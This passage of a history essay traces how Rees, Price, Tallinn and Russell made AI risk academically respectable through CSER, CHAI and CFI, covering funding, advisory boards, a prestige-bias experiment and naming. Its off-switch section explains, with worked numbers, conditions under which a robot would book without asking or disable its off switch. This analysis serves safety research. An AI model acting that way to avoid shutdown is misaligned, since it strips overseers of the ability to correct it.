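The Oxford centre got the university's name through Bostrom's job there and Martin's loyalty to his old university. CSER's founders, by contrast, set out to use Cambridge's name as part of Price's "reputational counterweight". Newspapers noticed the contrast between the institution and the subject, and the "Terminator centre" headline is funny only because readers think of Cambridge as serious.

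Unlike Oxford's name, Cambridge's could also suggest to readers that scientists were worried, as well as philosophers, because Rees was Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. News coverage of the announcement mentioned the University and Rees together, so it can't show which of them impressed people more.

By 2012 Cambridge also had Oxford's example. FHI had lasted seven years, more than twice its original term, and its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's founding executive director. One FHI member quoted by Sandberg thought the institute had helped later ones by proving that such a place could exist and giving them "legitimization".

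Berkeley's name probably meant most to computer scientists, whom Oxford's had not convinced. Sandberg recalls that people working in AI doubted that AI safety contained any real science. FHI's staff responded by speaking and publishing at AI conferences, which they would hardly have needed to do if an Oxford philosophy institute's name had been enough. CHAI started inside a leading AI laboratory, and the sceptics already knew its director as a colleague. It also described its subject in terms they used, as a problem of badly chosen objectives.

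## How Martin Rees and Huw Price opened Cambridge to the subject

In the summer of 2011, Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer, and that he spent much of his time trying to reduce that risk.

Price (2013) told this story in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, published in the *New York Times*. He already knew the idea behind Tallinn's worry, which the Cambridge-trained statistician I. J. Good had set out in 1965. Once machines can design better machines, they may go on improving themselves until they leave humans far behind. But Price had never met anyone who thought this was urgent, and it impressed him that a successful software engineer did. Price wrote that he had yet to see a strong case for Tallinn's degree of pessimism, but he also saw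 no compelling reason to be confident that humans would come through in reasonable shape.

Price was about to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, where he already knew Martin Rees. He decided he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles. He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, which Rees headed until 2012, and colleagues queued up to thank Tallinn for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren through Skype. Few others with Tallinn's opinions about AI could have expected such a friendly reception.

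### What each founder brought

Rees had the most standing of the three. Besides being Astronomer Royal, he had led the Royal Society for five years and sat in the House of Lords. He had also worried about catastrophe for a long time, so his opinions could not easily be attributed to Tallinn's money. When CSER gave its first public lecture, Whitehead reported in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* that Rees's 2003 book, *Our Final Century*, had put the chance that civilisation would end by 2100 as high as 50:50.

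Rees's main fear, however, was biotechnology. In interviews with the journalist Richard Sergay in about 2017, he described his "worst nightmare" as a fanatic who thinks there are too many people and has the skill to engineer a virus. He had once been scornful about runaway machine intelligence. In a passage quoted in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, he placed two of its best-known prophets, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". By the time he spoke to Sergay, he thought a computer takeover was still rather remote, but possible enough to deserve some thought. Rees therefore vouched for catastrophic risk as a general subject, which included AI alongside engineered diseases and extreme climate change.

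Rees also had a respectable precedent in the physicists who helped build the first atomic bomb. As a young man he had known some of them, including Hans Bethe and Joseph Rotblat, and he admired them for spending much of their later lives trying to control what they had helped create. Price drew a similar connection in his essay, noting that Bertrand Russell, after whom Price's chair was named, had spent his last years campaigning against nuclear war.

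Price had a senior post and contacts in both camps, and he was willing to do the organising. He has called himself an "enabler" and his work "academic engineering", meaning building the communities of researchers that a new problem needs. He also did much of the public arguing. Tallinn brought the original concern about AI and gave the first money, close to $200,000 according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*

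### From an announcement to a research team

By June 2012 the three had formed the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. In a statement in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), they said they wanted to direct a little of Cambridge's brainpower towards protecting humanity's future. They were unusually frank about also wanting to use some of the reputation that the University's scientific record had earned.

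The wider public heard about the plan on 25 November 2012. In the University of Cambridge announcement, Price asked what better place there could be to give these issues "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve". *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, an Associated Press story (Hui, 2012), quoted him as saying the founders were trying to "push it forward in the respectable scientific community".

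Rees and Price went public with the centre before it had premises or long-term funding. That makes sense if reputation was the main thing they had to offer, but it meant the centre was famous before it could employ a researcher.

The practical arrangements took most of 2013. CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the humanities and social sciences, agreed to house CSER and help with logistics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came on loan from FHI as acting manager, and Tallinn's gift let FHI hire someone to cover for him. Price had also approached FHI about joint funding soon after the announcement. This led Nick Bostrom to join him, Rees and the economist Partha Dasgupta in the January 2013 application to the European Research Council (ERC) for a programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk".

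The ERC application passed the first two rounds, and CSER later reported that it was "highly ranked" but had failed in the final one. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council in autumn 2013 also ranked highly but failed. CSER explained the ERC result by saying it had asked for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. Meanwhile it relied on private gifts. The two sponsors who added to Tallinn's money were not strangers won over by the founders' eminence. Matt Wage, who worked in finance, belonged to an effective altruist organisation, and Victoria Elenowitz, an investor, had earlier links to Cambridge's fundraising office.

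The ERC did fund work on the subject in August 2015, when it gave Bostrom €2 million to study how people should make decisions about speculative but potentially catastrophic threats, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). He proposed to look for something better than the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that society should avoid an action that might do serious harm until there is good evidence that it is safe. Philosophers and decision theorists already worked on such questions, whereas the Cambridge application had proposed a new science. That may explain the different results, though two decisions more than a year apart are not much evidence.

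The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave CSER its first major grant, $2,744,668 for the three years from October 2015, with Price as project director. This was about 14 times Tallinn's initial outlay. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that the grant paid for five postdoctoral researchers, and that traditional funders did not easily support such speculative, interdisciplinary work. CSER then found money elsewhere for more posts, in subjects such as synthetic biology and environmental tipping points. It grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016, according to the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016).

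The founders' standing brought them press coverage at once and a Cambridge host within a year, but a grant large enough for a research team took almost three years.

### The advisory board

CSER began by recruiting eminent supporters. The June 2012 notice listed eight advisers, including David Spiegelhalter, Cambridge's professor of the public understanding of risk; George Church, a Harvard geneticist; and David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University. Whitehead counted 26 in 2014, by which time the cosmologist Stephen Hawking had joined, and called their calibre "testament to how seriously the issue is being taken".

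The endorsements depended on one another. Tallinn persuaded Price that AI risk was worth looking into, partly because of who Tallinn was, and Price brought in Rees. With a former president of the Royal Society in charge, other eminent people could lend their names at little risk to their reputations, and each new name made it easier for the next person to agree. A journalist could then cite the whole list. An outsider cannot know how many of the 26 endorsers had examined the arguments about AI and how many trusted Rees.

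The advisers may not all have been endorsing the same thing. Price wrote of a Cambridge zoologist who was most worried about designer bacteria and thought AI risk comparatively far-fetched. Somebody with those views could happily support CSER. The first eight advisers were three philosophers, a geneticist, a physicist, a statistician, a lawyer and the founding director of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. None held a post in computer science. The list was good evidence that serious people thought technological catastrophe deserved research, but rather poor evidence that they thought so about AI in particular.

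Some members did a good deal more than lend their names. When CSER (2015) advertised its first research posts, it attached senior academics to the projects on offer:

- Dasgupta worked on the ethics of extreme risks, including whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis can cope with them.
- William Sutherland, a conservation biologist, worked on "horizon-scanning", a set of methods for spotting threats early that ecologists already used.
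- Robert Doubleday of the Centre for Science and Policy worked with Rees on how to make inventors more alert to risk without discouraging invention.

This help meant that a tiny centre with no senior staff could hire economists, biologists and philosophers and have them properly supervised. It also tied the new researchers to established fields. Price expected them to publish mainly in the journals of their own disciplines, and he thought most would go on to careers in those disciplines. Doubleday's centre also ran fellowships that introduced Cambridge academics to policymakers and people in industry. Hawking, Church, Chalmers and Spiegelhalter did not appear among the project leaders in that first round, so they probably helped CSER more through their reputations in these years.

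Dasgupta's and Sutherland's involvement is stronger evidence than Hawking's that colleagues accepted the subject, because supervising a researcher takes years and agreeing to join a board takes a few minutes. Hawking's name, however, meant far more to the press.

### A Nobel laureate and a novice

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured how much an author's fame affects reviewers' judgement of the same paper. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel economics prize in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, wrote a finance paper together. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. Both worked at Chapman University in California, so their university could not explain any difference in the reviews. They kept the paper off the internet until the experiment was over so that reviewers could not look up who had written it.

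The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some saw no name. The name in the invitation affected who agreed to review. Among those who replied, 38.5 per cent accepted when the invitation named Smith, compared with 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. The main comparison therefore included only the 313 reviewers whose invitations had named nobody.

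| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Showing Smith's name instead of no name multiplied the odds of avoiding a recommendation to reject by about 3.2. Tomkins and colleagues found a multiplier about half as large for famous authors in computer science, though their bar for fame was much lower than a Nobel Prize.

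Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions, although everyone had the same data. Huber and colleagues think this was a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to things the observer has not checked. Heavily cited reviewers showed no sign of being less affected than the rest.

The experiment used one paper and one laureate, so the exact figures may not apply to other cases. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* warns that controlled studies of this kind are few and can reach incompatible conclusions. The penalty for being unknown is also less certain than the bonus for being famous. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua judged the paper more favourably, and when they were included in the comparison, his disadvantage was no longer statistically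 significant, but Smith's advantage remained significant.

Even so, the experiment suggests how Rees and Hawking could help CSER. Reviewers in finance had a finished paper with data and still relied heavily on the author's name. People who heard about existential risk from AI in 2012 had far less to check, so they may have relied on names even more. They had less reason to do so, though, because Smith was writing about his own subject, while neither Rees nor Hawking was an authority on AI.

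A famous name does not guarantee approval, however. More than a fifth of the reviewers who saw Smith's name still wanted to reject the paper. The ERC ranked Rees and Dasgupta's application highly but did not fund it. Nobody knows how it would have ranked the same proposal from four unknown lecturers, but the result fits the idea that eminent applicants can get a doubtful subject considered carefully more easily than they can get it funded.

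The experiment is also a reason to discount the endorsements. If Smith's name can halve a paper's rejection rate whatever the paper's merits, the support of famous people will make a weak case look better too.

### Neither founder was an expert on AI

An obvious objection to CSER was that Rees, a cosmologist, and Price, a philosopher, had no special knowledge of AI, and that Tallinn was a software engineer rather than an AI researcher. The founders accepted the premise. Price wrote in 2013 that he claimed no great expertise, and told Sergay that his estimates came mostly from talking to people who knew more than he did. Rees said that scientists have "no special expertise outside a particular area", and by that standard his own support is not evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

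They answered that their job was to bring the experts together. Rees said Cambridge could use its "convening power" to assemble some of the world's best scientists to work out which scenarios were science fiction and which were real enough to worry about. He said he would feel negligent if he did not use his position to do this. Their answer is a good one, since a respected outsider with many contacts may be better placed to found a centre than a specialist with a theory to defend. But this approach works only if the right experts come, and in June 2012 the list of advisers did not include the people who built AI.

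In January 2015 CSER helped the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organise a conference where research leaders from Google, DeepMind and universities could discuss the risks away from journalists. An open letter from the meeting called for research on making AI beneficial as well as more capable, and thousands of researchers signed it. CSER's founders also welcomed people who disagreed with them. Price described Margaret Boden, a pioneer of cognitive science in Britain, as a great supporter of CSER who doubted that machines would match the full range of human intelligence in this century or the next.

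Price also thought that part of the case needed no technical knowledge, and in his *New York Times* essay he argued it in three steps. Biological accidents, such as the size of head that fits through the birth canal, set the level of human intelligence. That intelligence is why humans dominate other species. Technology will probably get round the biological limits, and then humans may no longer be in charge. To those who said that machines would never truly think, Price replied that what matters is whether they can control the environment better than people do. An automated furniture factory could be dangerous without being able to do philosophy. To those who said that machine intelligence was impossible, he replied that the brain already produces intelligence from ordinary matter, so engineers could in principle do the same.

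A philosopher is as well qualified as anyone to make this argument, and it shows reasonably well that the danger is possible. But it provides little evidence about when such machines might arrive, what they would be like or whether anybody could make them safe. Only people who understand how AI systems work can address those questions. Rees added that experts have a poor record of prediction too, citing management consultants who failed to foresee how fast mobile phones would spread. That record is a fair reason not to wait for the experts to agree, but it also weakens the promise that a gathering of experts could sort real dangers from science fiction.

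When Sergay asked whether AI had any guard rails yet, Price said there had been some technical progress but that he was not well qualified to describe it. He suggested asking Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

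## How Stuart Russell brought the subject into computer science

Many people who work in AI first learned the subject from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published in 1995. TIME's *Stuart Russell* reports that 1,547 colleges and universities in 134 countries use it. When it came out, Russell had been a professor at Berkeley for about a decade, and he later held an endowed chair in engineering there. Rees and Price could say with authority that catastrophic risks deserved study, but they relied on other people's judgement about AI, whereas Russell could judge the technical claims himself. When he said that his own field might be dangerous, his colleagues could not easily put it down to ignorance or a dislike of technology.

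### From a textbook's last pages to an open letter

In *Human Compatible*, his book on controlling advanced AI, Russell (2019) recalls that the 1995 textbook ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most of the field had no interest in AI's long-term effects. By 2010 more people were worried, but they were mostly outsiders. Russell says that by 2013 he was convinced that the issue belonged in mainstream AI research and might be the most important one facing humanity.

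Russell says he first tried out his ideas about AI risk in public in November 2013, at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. Most of the audience were retired people without a scientific background. He asked them to imagine that aliens had written to say they would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and compared the panic this would cause with the world's indifference to superintelligent AI. He told them that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. His keynote at Oxford that September is sometimes taken as the start of his public involvement, but the evidence is thin. PT-AI's *Programme* (2013) lists him as the opening speaker, with the title "Rationality and Intelligence", which doesn't suggest a talk about risk.

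A film brought Russell a much larger audience. In April 2014 National Public Radio asked him about *Transcendence*, so he stopped at a cinema in Boston and watched anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor played by Johnny Depp. On 19 April the *Huffington Post* published a review of it, which Russell had written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The review repeated his Dulwich line about the biggest event in history. After that, Russell writes, he was "publicly committed" to the view that his field might endanger humanity.

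The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* was much the same article, but its headline named only Hawking. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported on its website that the text listed FHI and CSER among the few places doing serious research on the subject. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board (Moss, 2014), so this praise was not independent. Russell had joined the board by February 2014, giving CSER a senior computer scientist as an adviser, which it had lacked in June 2012.

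Russell then drafted the open letter on research priorities from the January 2015 conference and was the first to sign it, according to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. Researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft also signed. The letter contained the sentence "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do," which few engineers could object to. Someone who worried only about faulty self-driving cars could honestly sign it. The signatures therefore show that AI researchers were willing to discuss safety in public, but not that they shared Russell's fears about superintelligence.

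### Why AI researchers had kept away

In February 2014 Russell told GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy later grew, why his colleagues were reluctant. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), some AI researchers associated the danger with science fiction and with a fringe of people who lacked technical credentials. Others heard talk of risk as an attack on their field by people afraid of technology. Most were also busy with more immediate problems. A few years earlier, the field's main professional association had convened a panel on the risks, which primarily concluded that the technology was too far off to worry about.

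Russell answers the last point with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to assume that experts are right when they say something will never happen. But AI researchers have often been too optimistic, as Russell acknowledges. In 1956 the field's founders hoped to make a significant advance on language, abstraction and self-improvement in one summer.

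Russell told colleagues who felt attacked that safety was in their interest, because society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if people thought it safe. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* summarises his related argument that AI researchers should treat safety as an intrinsic part of their work, as fusion researchers treat containment. He also dismissed the fear that people who raised the risk would call for regulation of basic research, and an AI researcher could accept all these arguments without giving anything up.

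Russell told GiveWell that the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework. Without one, a computer scientist who took the danger seriously had no well-defined problem to work on and nothing to publish. He suggested that about a dozen researchers go on a retreat for a week or two to devise a framework. He expected it to take a few more years to publish the framework and get some useful results, and thought government science agencies were unlikely to fund research before then.

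### A machine that pursues the wrong objective well

*AI and Uncertainty* dates Russell's central idea to a winter evening in 2014, when he was riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It occurred to him that designers should build machines that work with people to achieve goals people can't fully state, instead of giving a machine an objective and stepping back.

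Researchers had generally called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives. By that definition, a perfect optimiser given the wrong objective would still pursue it as effectively as possible. Russell likes to compare the problem to that of King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold and found that his food turned to gold too.

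Writing a more careful objective helps only up to a point, because people forget to mention things they take for granted. In one of Russell's examples, a machine manages the climate with an objective that covers things people care about, such as sea level, temperature and rainfall, but leaves out the colour of the sky, which they also care about. The machine will turn the sky orange if doing so improves rainfall slightly.

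Russell's alternative has three principles, which he set out in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) published:

1. The robot's only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible.
2. At first, the robot is uncertain what those values are.
3. Human behaviour is the best source of information about them.

Researchers already had a method for the third principle in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a person's goals from their actions. Russell's Berkeley colleague Pieter Abbeel had used it to teach model helicopters aerobatics. Copying an expert pilot's control movements worked badly because conditions always differed slightly between flights. Abbeel's program inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly and flew it better than the pilot did.

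The method needed changing before it could produce a helpful robot. A robot that watches Russell's morning routine should learn that he wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself. People also behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. In August 2016, the month CHAI opened, Russell and his colleagues published a version that treats the human and the robot as players in a game, in which the robot tries to help the human without knowing exactly what she wants (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). Russell later called this an "assistance game".

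*Human Compatible* gives an example in which Harriet values paperclips at 45 cents each and staples at 55 cents, and Robbie the robot doesn't know this. Harriet first makes two items. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If Harriet were alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth $49.50 to her. If she makes one of each instead, worth $1.00, he will make 50 of each, worth $50.00. Harriet gives up 10 cents to gain 50 cents. A program that interpreted her choice as if she were alone would wrongly infer that she valued the two equally.

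This was ordinary game theory and probability, which AI researchers already used. They could check it for errors or extend it without first deciding whether superintelligence was likely.

### The off-switch game

Russell argued that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. As he put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He was responding to people who argued that a machine would have no reason to resist being turned off unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had already tried to design a goal that would remove the reason to disable the switch. At best, the resulting robot was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

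Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, found conditions under which a robot would actively prefer to leave the switch working. Russell was one of the four who wrote the paper, and his book works through an example with numbers. Robbie is thinking of booking Harriet a hotel. He believes that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. He has three options:

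- He can book now. The average of the possible values is +10.
- He can switch himself off, which is worth 0.
- He can explain the plan and wait, leaving Harriet free to switch him off. There is a 40 per cent chance that the booking is bad for her, in which case she stops him and the result is 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that it is good, with an average value of +30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30, or +18.

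Robbie does best by waiting. Harriet will block the plan only if it is bad for her, and in those cases it would have left her 20 worse off on average. Avoiding a 40 per cent chance of losing 20 is worth 8, which is the difference between 18 and 10.

The same reasoning works for any plan with value *U* to Harriet. Acting at once is worth the average of *U*, written E[*U*], and switching off is worth 0. If Harriet always chooses correctly, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], because she turns every negative outcome into 0. This is never less than the better of the other two options, and it is more whenever Robbie is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

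AI researchers had usually ignored this kind of uncertainty, with good reason. A machine that can't learn anything more about its objective may as well use the average, so Robbie would value the hotel at +10 and book it. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a human reaching for the off switch gives the machine new information about its objective.

### When the result fails

The proof assumes that Harriet never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that she chooses wrongly at a rate *e*, whatever the plan is worth. Blocking a good plan loses 30 on average, and allowing a bad one loses 20, so waiting is worth 18 − 26*e*.

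| Harriet's error rate | Value of waiting | Robbie's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 18.0 | Wait |
| 10% | 15.4 | Wait |
| 30% | 10.2 | Wait, but only just |
| 40% | 7.6 | Book without asking |
| 50% | 5.0 | Book without asking |

Once Harriet is wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time, Robbie does better to ignore her. People may sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not be able to switch the car off.

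A confident robot has much less reason to wait. If Robbie is sure the hotel is worth exactly +10, he can't learn anything from Harriet's decision. Waiting is worth 10 if she never makes a mistake but only 9.9 if she wrongly stops him one time in 100, so he books the hotel without waiting. That does no harm if he is right about what she wants, but he may be sure and still be wrong. Suppose Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents, but Robbie's designers built him to assume a value between 25 and 75 cents. As he watches her, he will become more and more certain that the value is 25 cents, and eventually he will stop consulting her.

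This is a serious weakness, since people most need an off switch when a machine is confident and mistaken. Russell's remedy is for the machine to give some probability to every preference people could have, including ones nobody has thought of. He admits this is difficult and that he knows of no working machine that does it. Designers also cannot make a robot as uncertain as possible as a precaution, because it would be too unsure of what people want to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that usefulness falls more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from.

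Robbie may also skip the question if Harriet's time is valuable. In the hotel example, he will do so if interrupting her reduces the value to her by more than 8. The game also gives him only one way to learn what she wants. If he had another, he might disable the switch, find out for himself and then decide.

Other researchers soon built on the paper. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticised the earlier paper's assumptions about beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic, and proved a more general result in which the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. An Australian Research Council grant helped fund the work, which grew out of a workshop connected with Yudkowsky's institute.

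Russell does not think the problem is solved. He writes that arguments that assume a robot has some purpose are useful for intuition but "cannot lead to theorems about real machines". Even AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, does not have a clear purpose in this sense. Its designers trained it to win, yet it plays more or less at random when it calculates that it has lost.

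### The launch of CHAI

Russell had some money for this research before CHAI existed. Open Philanthropy listed about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA (the US military's research agency), and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, the funder of CFI. Most of this money was already committed or soon would be.

Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a new centre without substantial additional funding. Rees and Price had announced CSER before seeking most of its funding, but Russell already had a chair, students and a research programme, so he could wait. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, which was months away and far from certain, and it knew of no other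 funder likely to provide a substantial sum soon. In August 2016 it recommended its grant of $5,555,550 over five years.

Seven other professors joined Russell as co-investigators or collaborators:

| University | Researchers |
| --- | --- |
| Berkeley | Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan (computer science), Tom Griffiths (psychology and cognitive science) |
| Cornell | Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern (computer science) |
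| Michigan | Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja (computer science) |

Six of the seven were computer scientists, but several of the planned topics, such as how a machine can learn values from text and video, would have interested AI researchers who didn't worry about catastrophe. The list of names is good evidence that respected people found Russell's technical questions worthwhile, but weaker evidence that they shared his reasons for asking them.

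Open Philanthropy hoped a centre would make it easier for newcomers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it, and give people already in the field more time for it. It also wanted a well-funded centre at a major university to "solidify the place of this work" within AI and machine learning. Its research on how philanthropists build new fields had given it the impression that successful efforts very often involved funding academic centres. Russell himself was another reason, because Open Philanthropy considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation across the field.

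### The two-year forecast

Open Philanthropy gave its forecast for CHAI's spending and reputation a 50 per cent chance of coming true by about August 2018. The grant page does not record whether it did.

CHAI probably passed the reputation test, which required a good opinion from only one adviser. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* (2019), Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 in January 2019 for engineers to work with CHAI, after talking to professors and students and concluding that the engineers could help the centre make more progress. It added $200,000 for students and postdocs later that year. In 2021 it renewed its support with a grant that now stands at $11,955,246 over five years. Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have doubled its support if its own advisers had thought poorly of the centre.

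The spending test, at least $2 million a year, is more doubtful. The first grant covered little more than half of that, so CHAI would have needed to find nearly as much again elsewhere or spend the grant early. It was also slow to hire. *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a page on the volunteer-run Timelines wiki, dates the arrival of CHAI's assistant director to October 2017 and the appointment of its first research scientist to March 2018. Paying students and professors could still have brought spending to $2 million, but the forecast as a whole looks more likely to have failed than to have come true. Even an official verdict would have been limited evidence, since Open Philanthropy says its forecasters typically score their own forecasts.

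### Dependence on one professor

Open Philanthropy wrote that Russell seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than "any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware". Other established researchers were interested, and in 2014 Russell had suggested that GiveWell also speak to Selman, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. But Open Philanthropy judged that none of them matched Russell in both seniority and concern, so it had no obvious second choice. If he had lost interest in 2016, Berkeley would probably not have had a centre of this kind for some years.

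Russell's personal standing remained useful after the launch. *Book Review* (2020), on the blog Slate Star Codex, called *Human Compatible* "a crystallized proof" that leading scientists now considered AI safety a worthy subject for a book. The review said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had once served that purpose but was older and written by a philosopher. Judea Pearl, one of the best-known AI researchers, wrote in an endorsement that *Human Compatible* had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns. Other AI researchers, such as Oren Etzioni, were not persuaded. Open Philanthropy evidently valued the book, since it recommended $17,000 for a publicity firm to promote it.

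CHAI depended nearly as much on one funder. By June 2022 it had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The two other donors listed had given about $900,000 between them.

Russell hoped to reduce the field's reliance on a few senior people by training new researchers. When CHAI opened, he told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted to find excellent doctoral students and postdocs who would carry on the research. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the off-switch paper, was a graduate student when he wrote it, and Dragan, the second author, was an assistant professor.

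## How broader wording won money from a mainstream academic funder

Unlike Russell, CFI's founders had to convince a funder with no prior commitment to the subject. In 2015 they persuaded the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, with a proposal for a centre whose name did not refer to risk or catastrophe.

The titles of earlier grant applications suggest that broader wording helped. The European Research Council (ERC) had turned down "A New Science of Existential Risk", but in 2015 it funded the Bostrom project that Sandberg calls "Uncertainty and Precaution", and Templeton paid for CSER's programme on "Managing Extreme Technological Risk". Neither funded title included the word "existential". By then, though, *Superintelligence* and Russell's open letter had also made the subject better known, so the new wording can't fully explain the funding.

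### What the names committed people to

An academic who joins a centre with "existential risk" in its name appears to accept that something might wipe out humanity, and colleagues who find this silly can say so without reading any of the research. "The future of intelligence" names a topic that people can study whether they expect AI to be wonderful, dreadful or disappointing, and the word "intelligence" leaves room for psychologists and for biologists who study animal minds. "Human-compatible AI" names a goal that few engineers would oppose, though it implies that some AI might not be compatible with humans, which is what worries Russell.

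CSER's blunt name was useful with Tallinn and other donors who already feared a catastrophe. They could see at once what the centre would do with their money, which would have been much less clear from "the future of intelligence".

FHI had chosen a broad name in 2005, and it kept its public statements broad too. Sandberg collected the successive versions from its website:

| Year | FHI's description of its purpose |
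| --- | --- |
| 2005 | To become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects" |
| 2007 | To "pursue big picture questions for humanity" |
| 2008 | To "bring excellent scholarship to bear" on those questions |
| 2010 | To bring "careful thinking" to bear on them |
| 2011 | "The leading research centre" on big-picture questions for civilisation |
| 2016 | To "shed light on crucial considerations for humanity's future" |
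| 2017 | To explore "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future" |
| 2020 | A "unique world-leading research center" with much the same aims |

None of these statements mentions existential risk, extinction or AI. Sandberg calls the 2008 version "blander", and it would suit almost any humanities institute. It dates from when FHI was short of money and needed outside academics to approve its appointments. By 2017, with Open Philanthropy's support, FHI was offering to help bring about a good future as well as think about one. Money may explain the change of tone, though the 2005 version was also ambitious. Bland statements did not win FHI much mainstream money for existential risk in its early years, so CFI's tactful name cannot be the only reason it won funding.

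### The Leverhulme Trust's competition

The soap manufacturer William Lever, later Lord Leverhulme, left the money for the Leverhulme Trust when he died in 1925. The Trust gave out about £110 million in 2015 (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). It liked to fund unusual projects, and one of that year's fellowships went to a philosopher writing a book about nothingness.

In December 2014 the Leverhulme Trust announced a competition for new research centres, each of which could receive up to £10 million over ten years. Its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) invited "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" that would combine disciplines and transform understanding of a topic important to society. The Trust added that it had a reputation for supporting research that was "perhaps somewhat higher risk". CSER had blamed its failure at the ERC partly on not belonging to a traditional discipline, but this competition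 came close to requiring applicants to work across disciplines.

Each university could enter only one bid as the lead applicant. *Picking Winners* (2015), by a research officer at a British university, describes how ten groups there wrote three-page proposals and a panel from several faculties had to compare "apples and pears" to choose one. Cambridge presumably held a similar contest. If so, it preferred a centre on the future of AI to its academics' other proposals, which was a considerable endorsement before the Trust had even seen the bid.

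The same research officer reports that a proposed centre could have no existing equivalent anywhere in the world. Another centre on existential risk would have had difficulty meeting that condition, since Cambridge already had CSER and Oxford had FHI. A centre for all the effects of AI could meet it more easily. When CFI opened, the University of Cambridge (2016) called it the first of its kind to "examine both risks and benefits, short and long term". The broad wording therefore probably helped even with people who did not object to the words "existential risk".

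The Trust also chose centres for forensic science at Dundee, new materials at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield. Together the four centres could receive up to £40 million, more than a third of what the Trust awarded that year, if its total counted the grants in full. Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* quotes the Trust's director, Gordon Marshall, calling the centres a "vote-of-confidence" in Britain's outstanding researchers.

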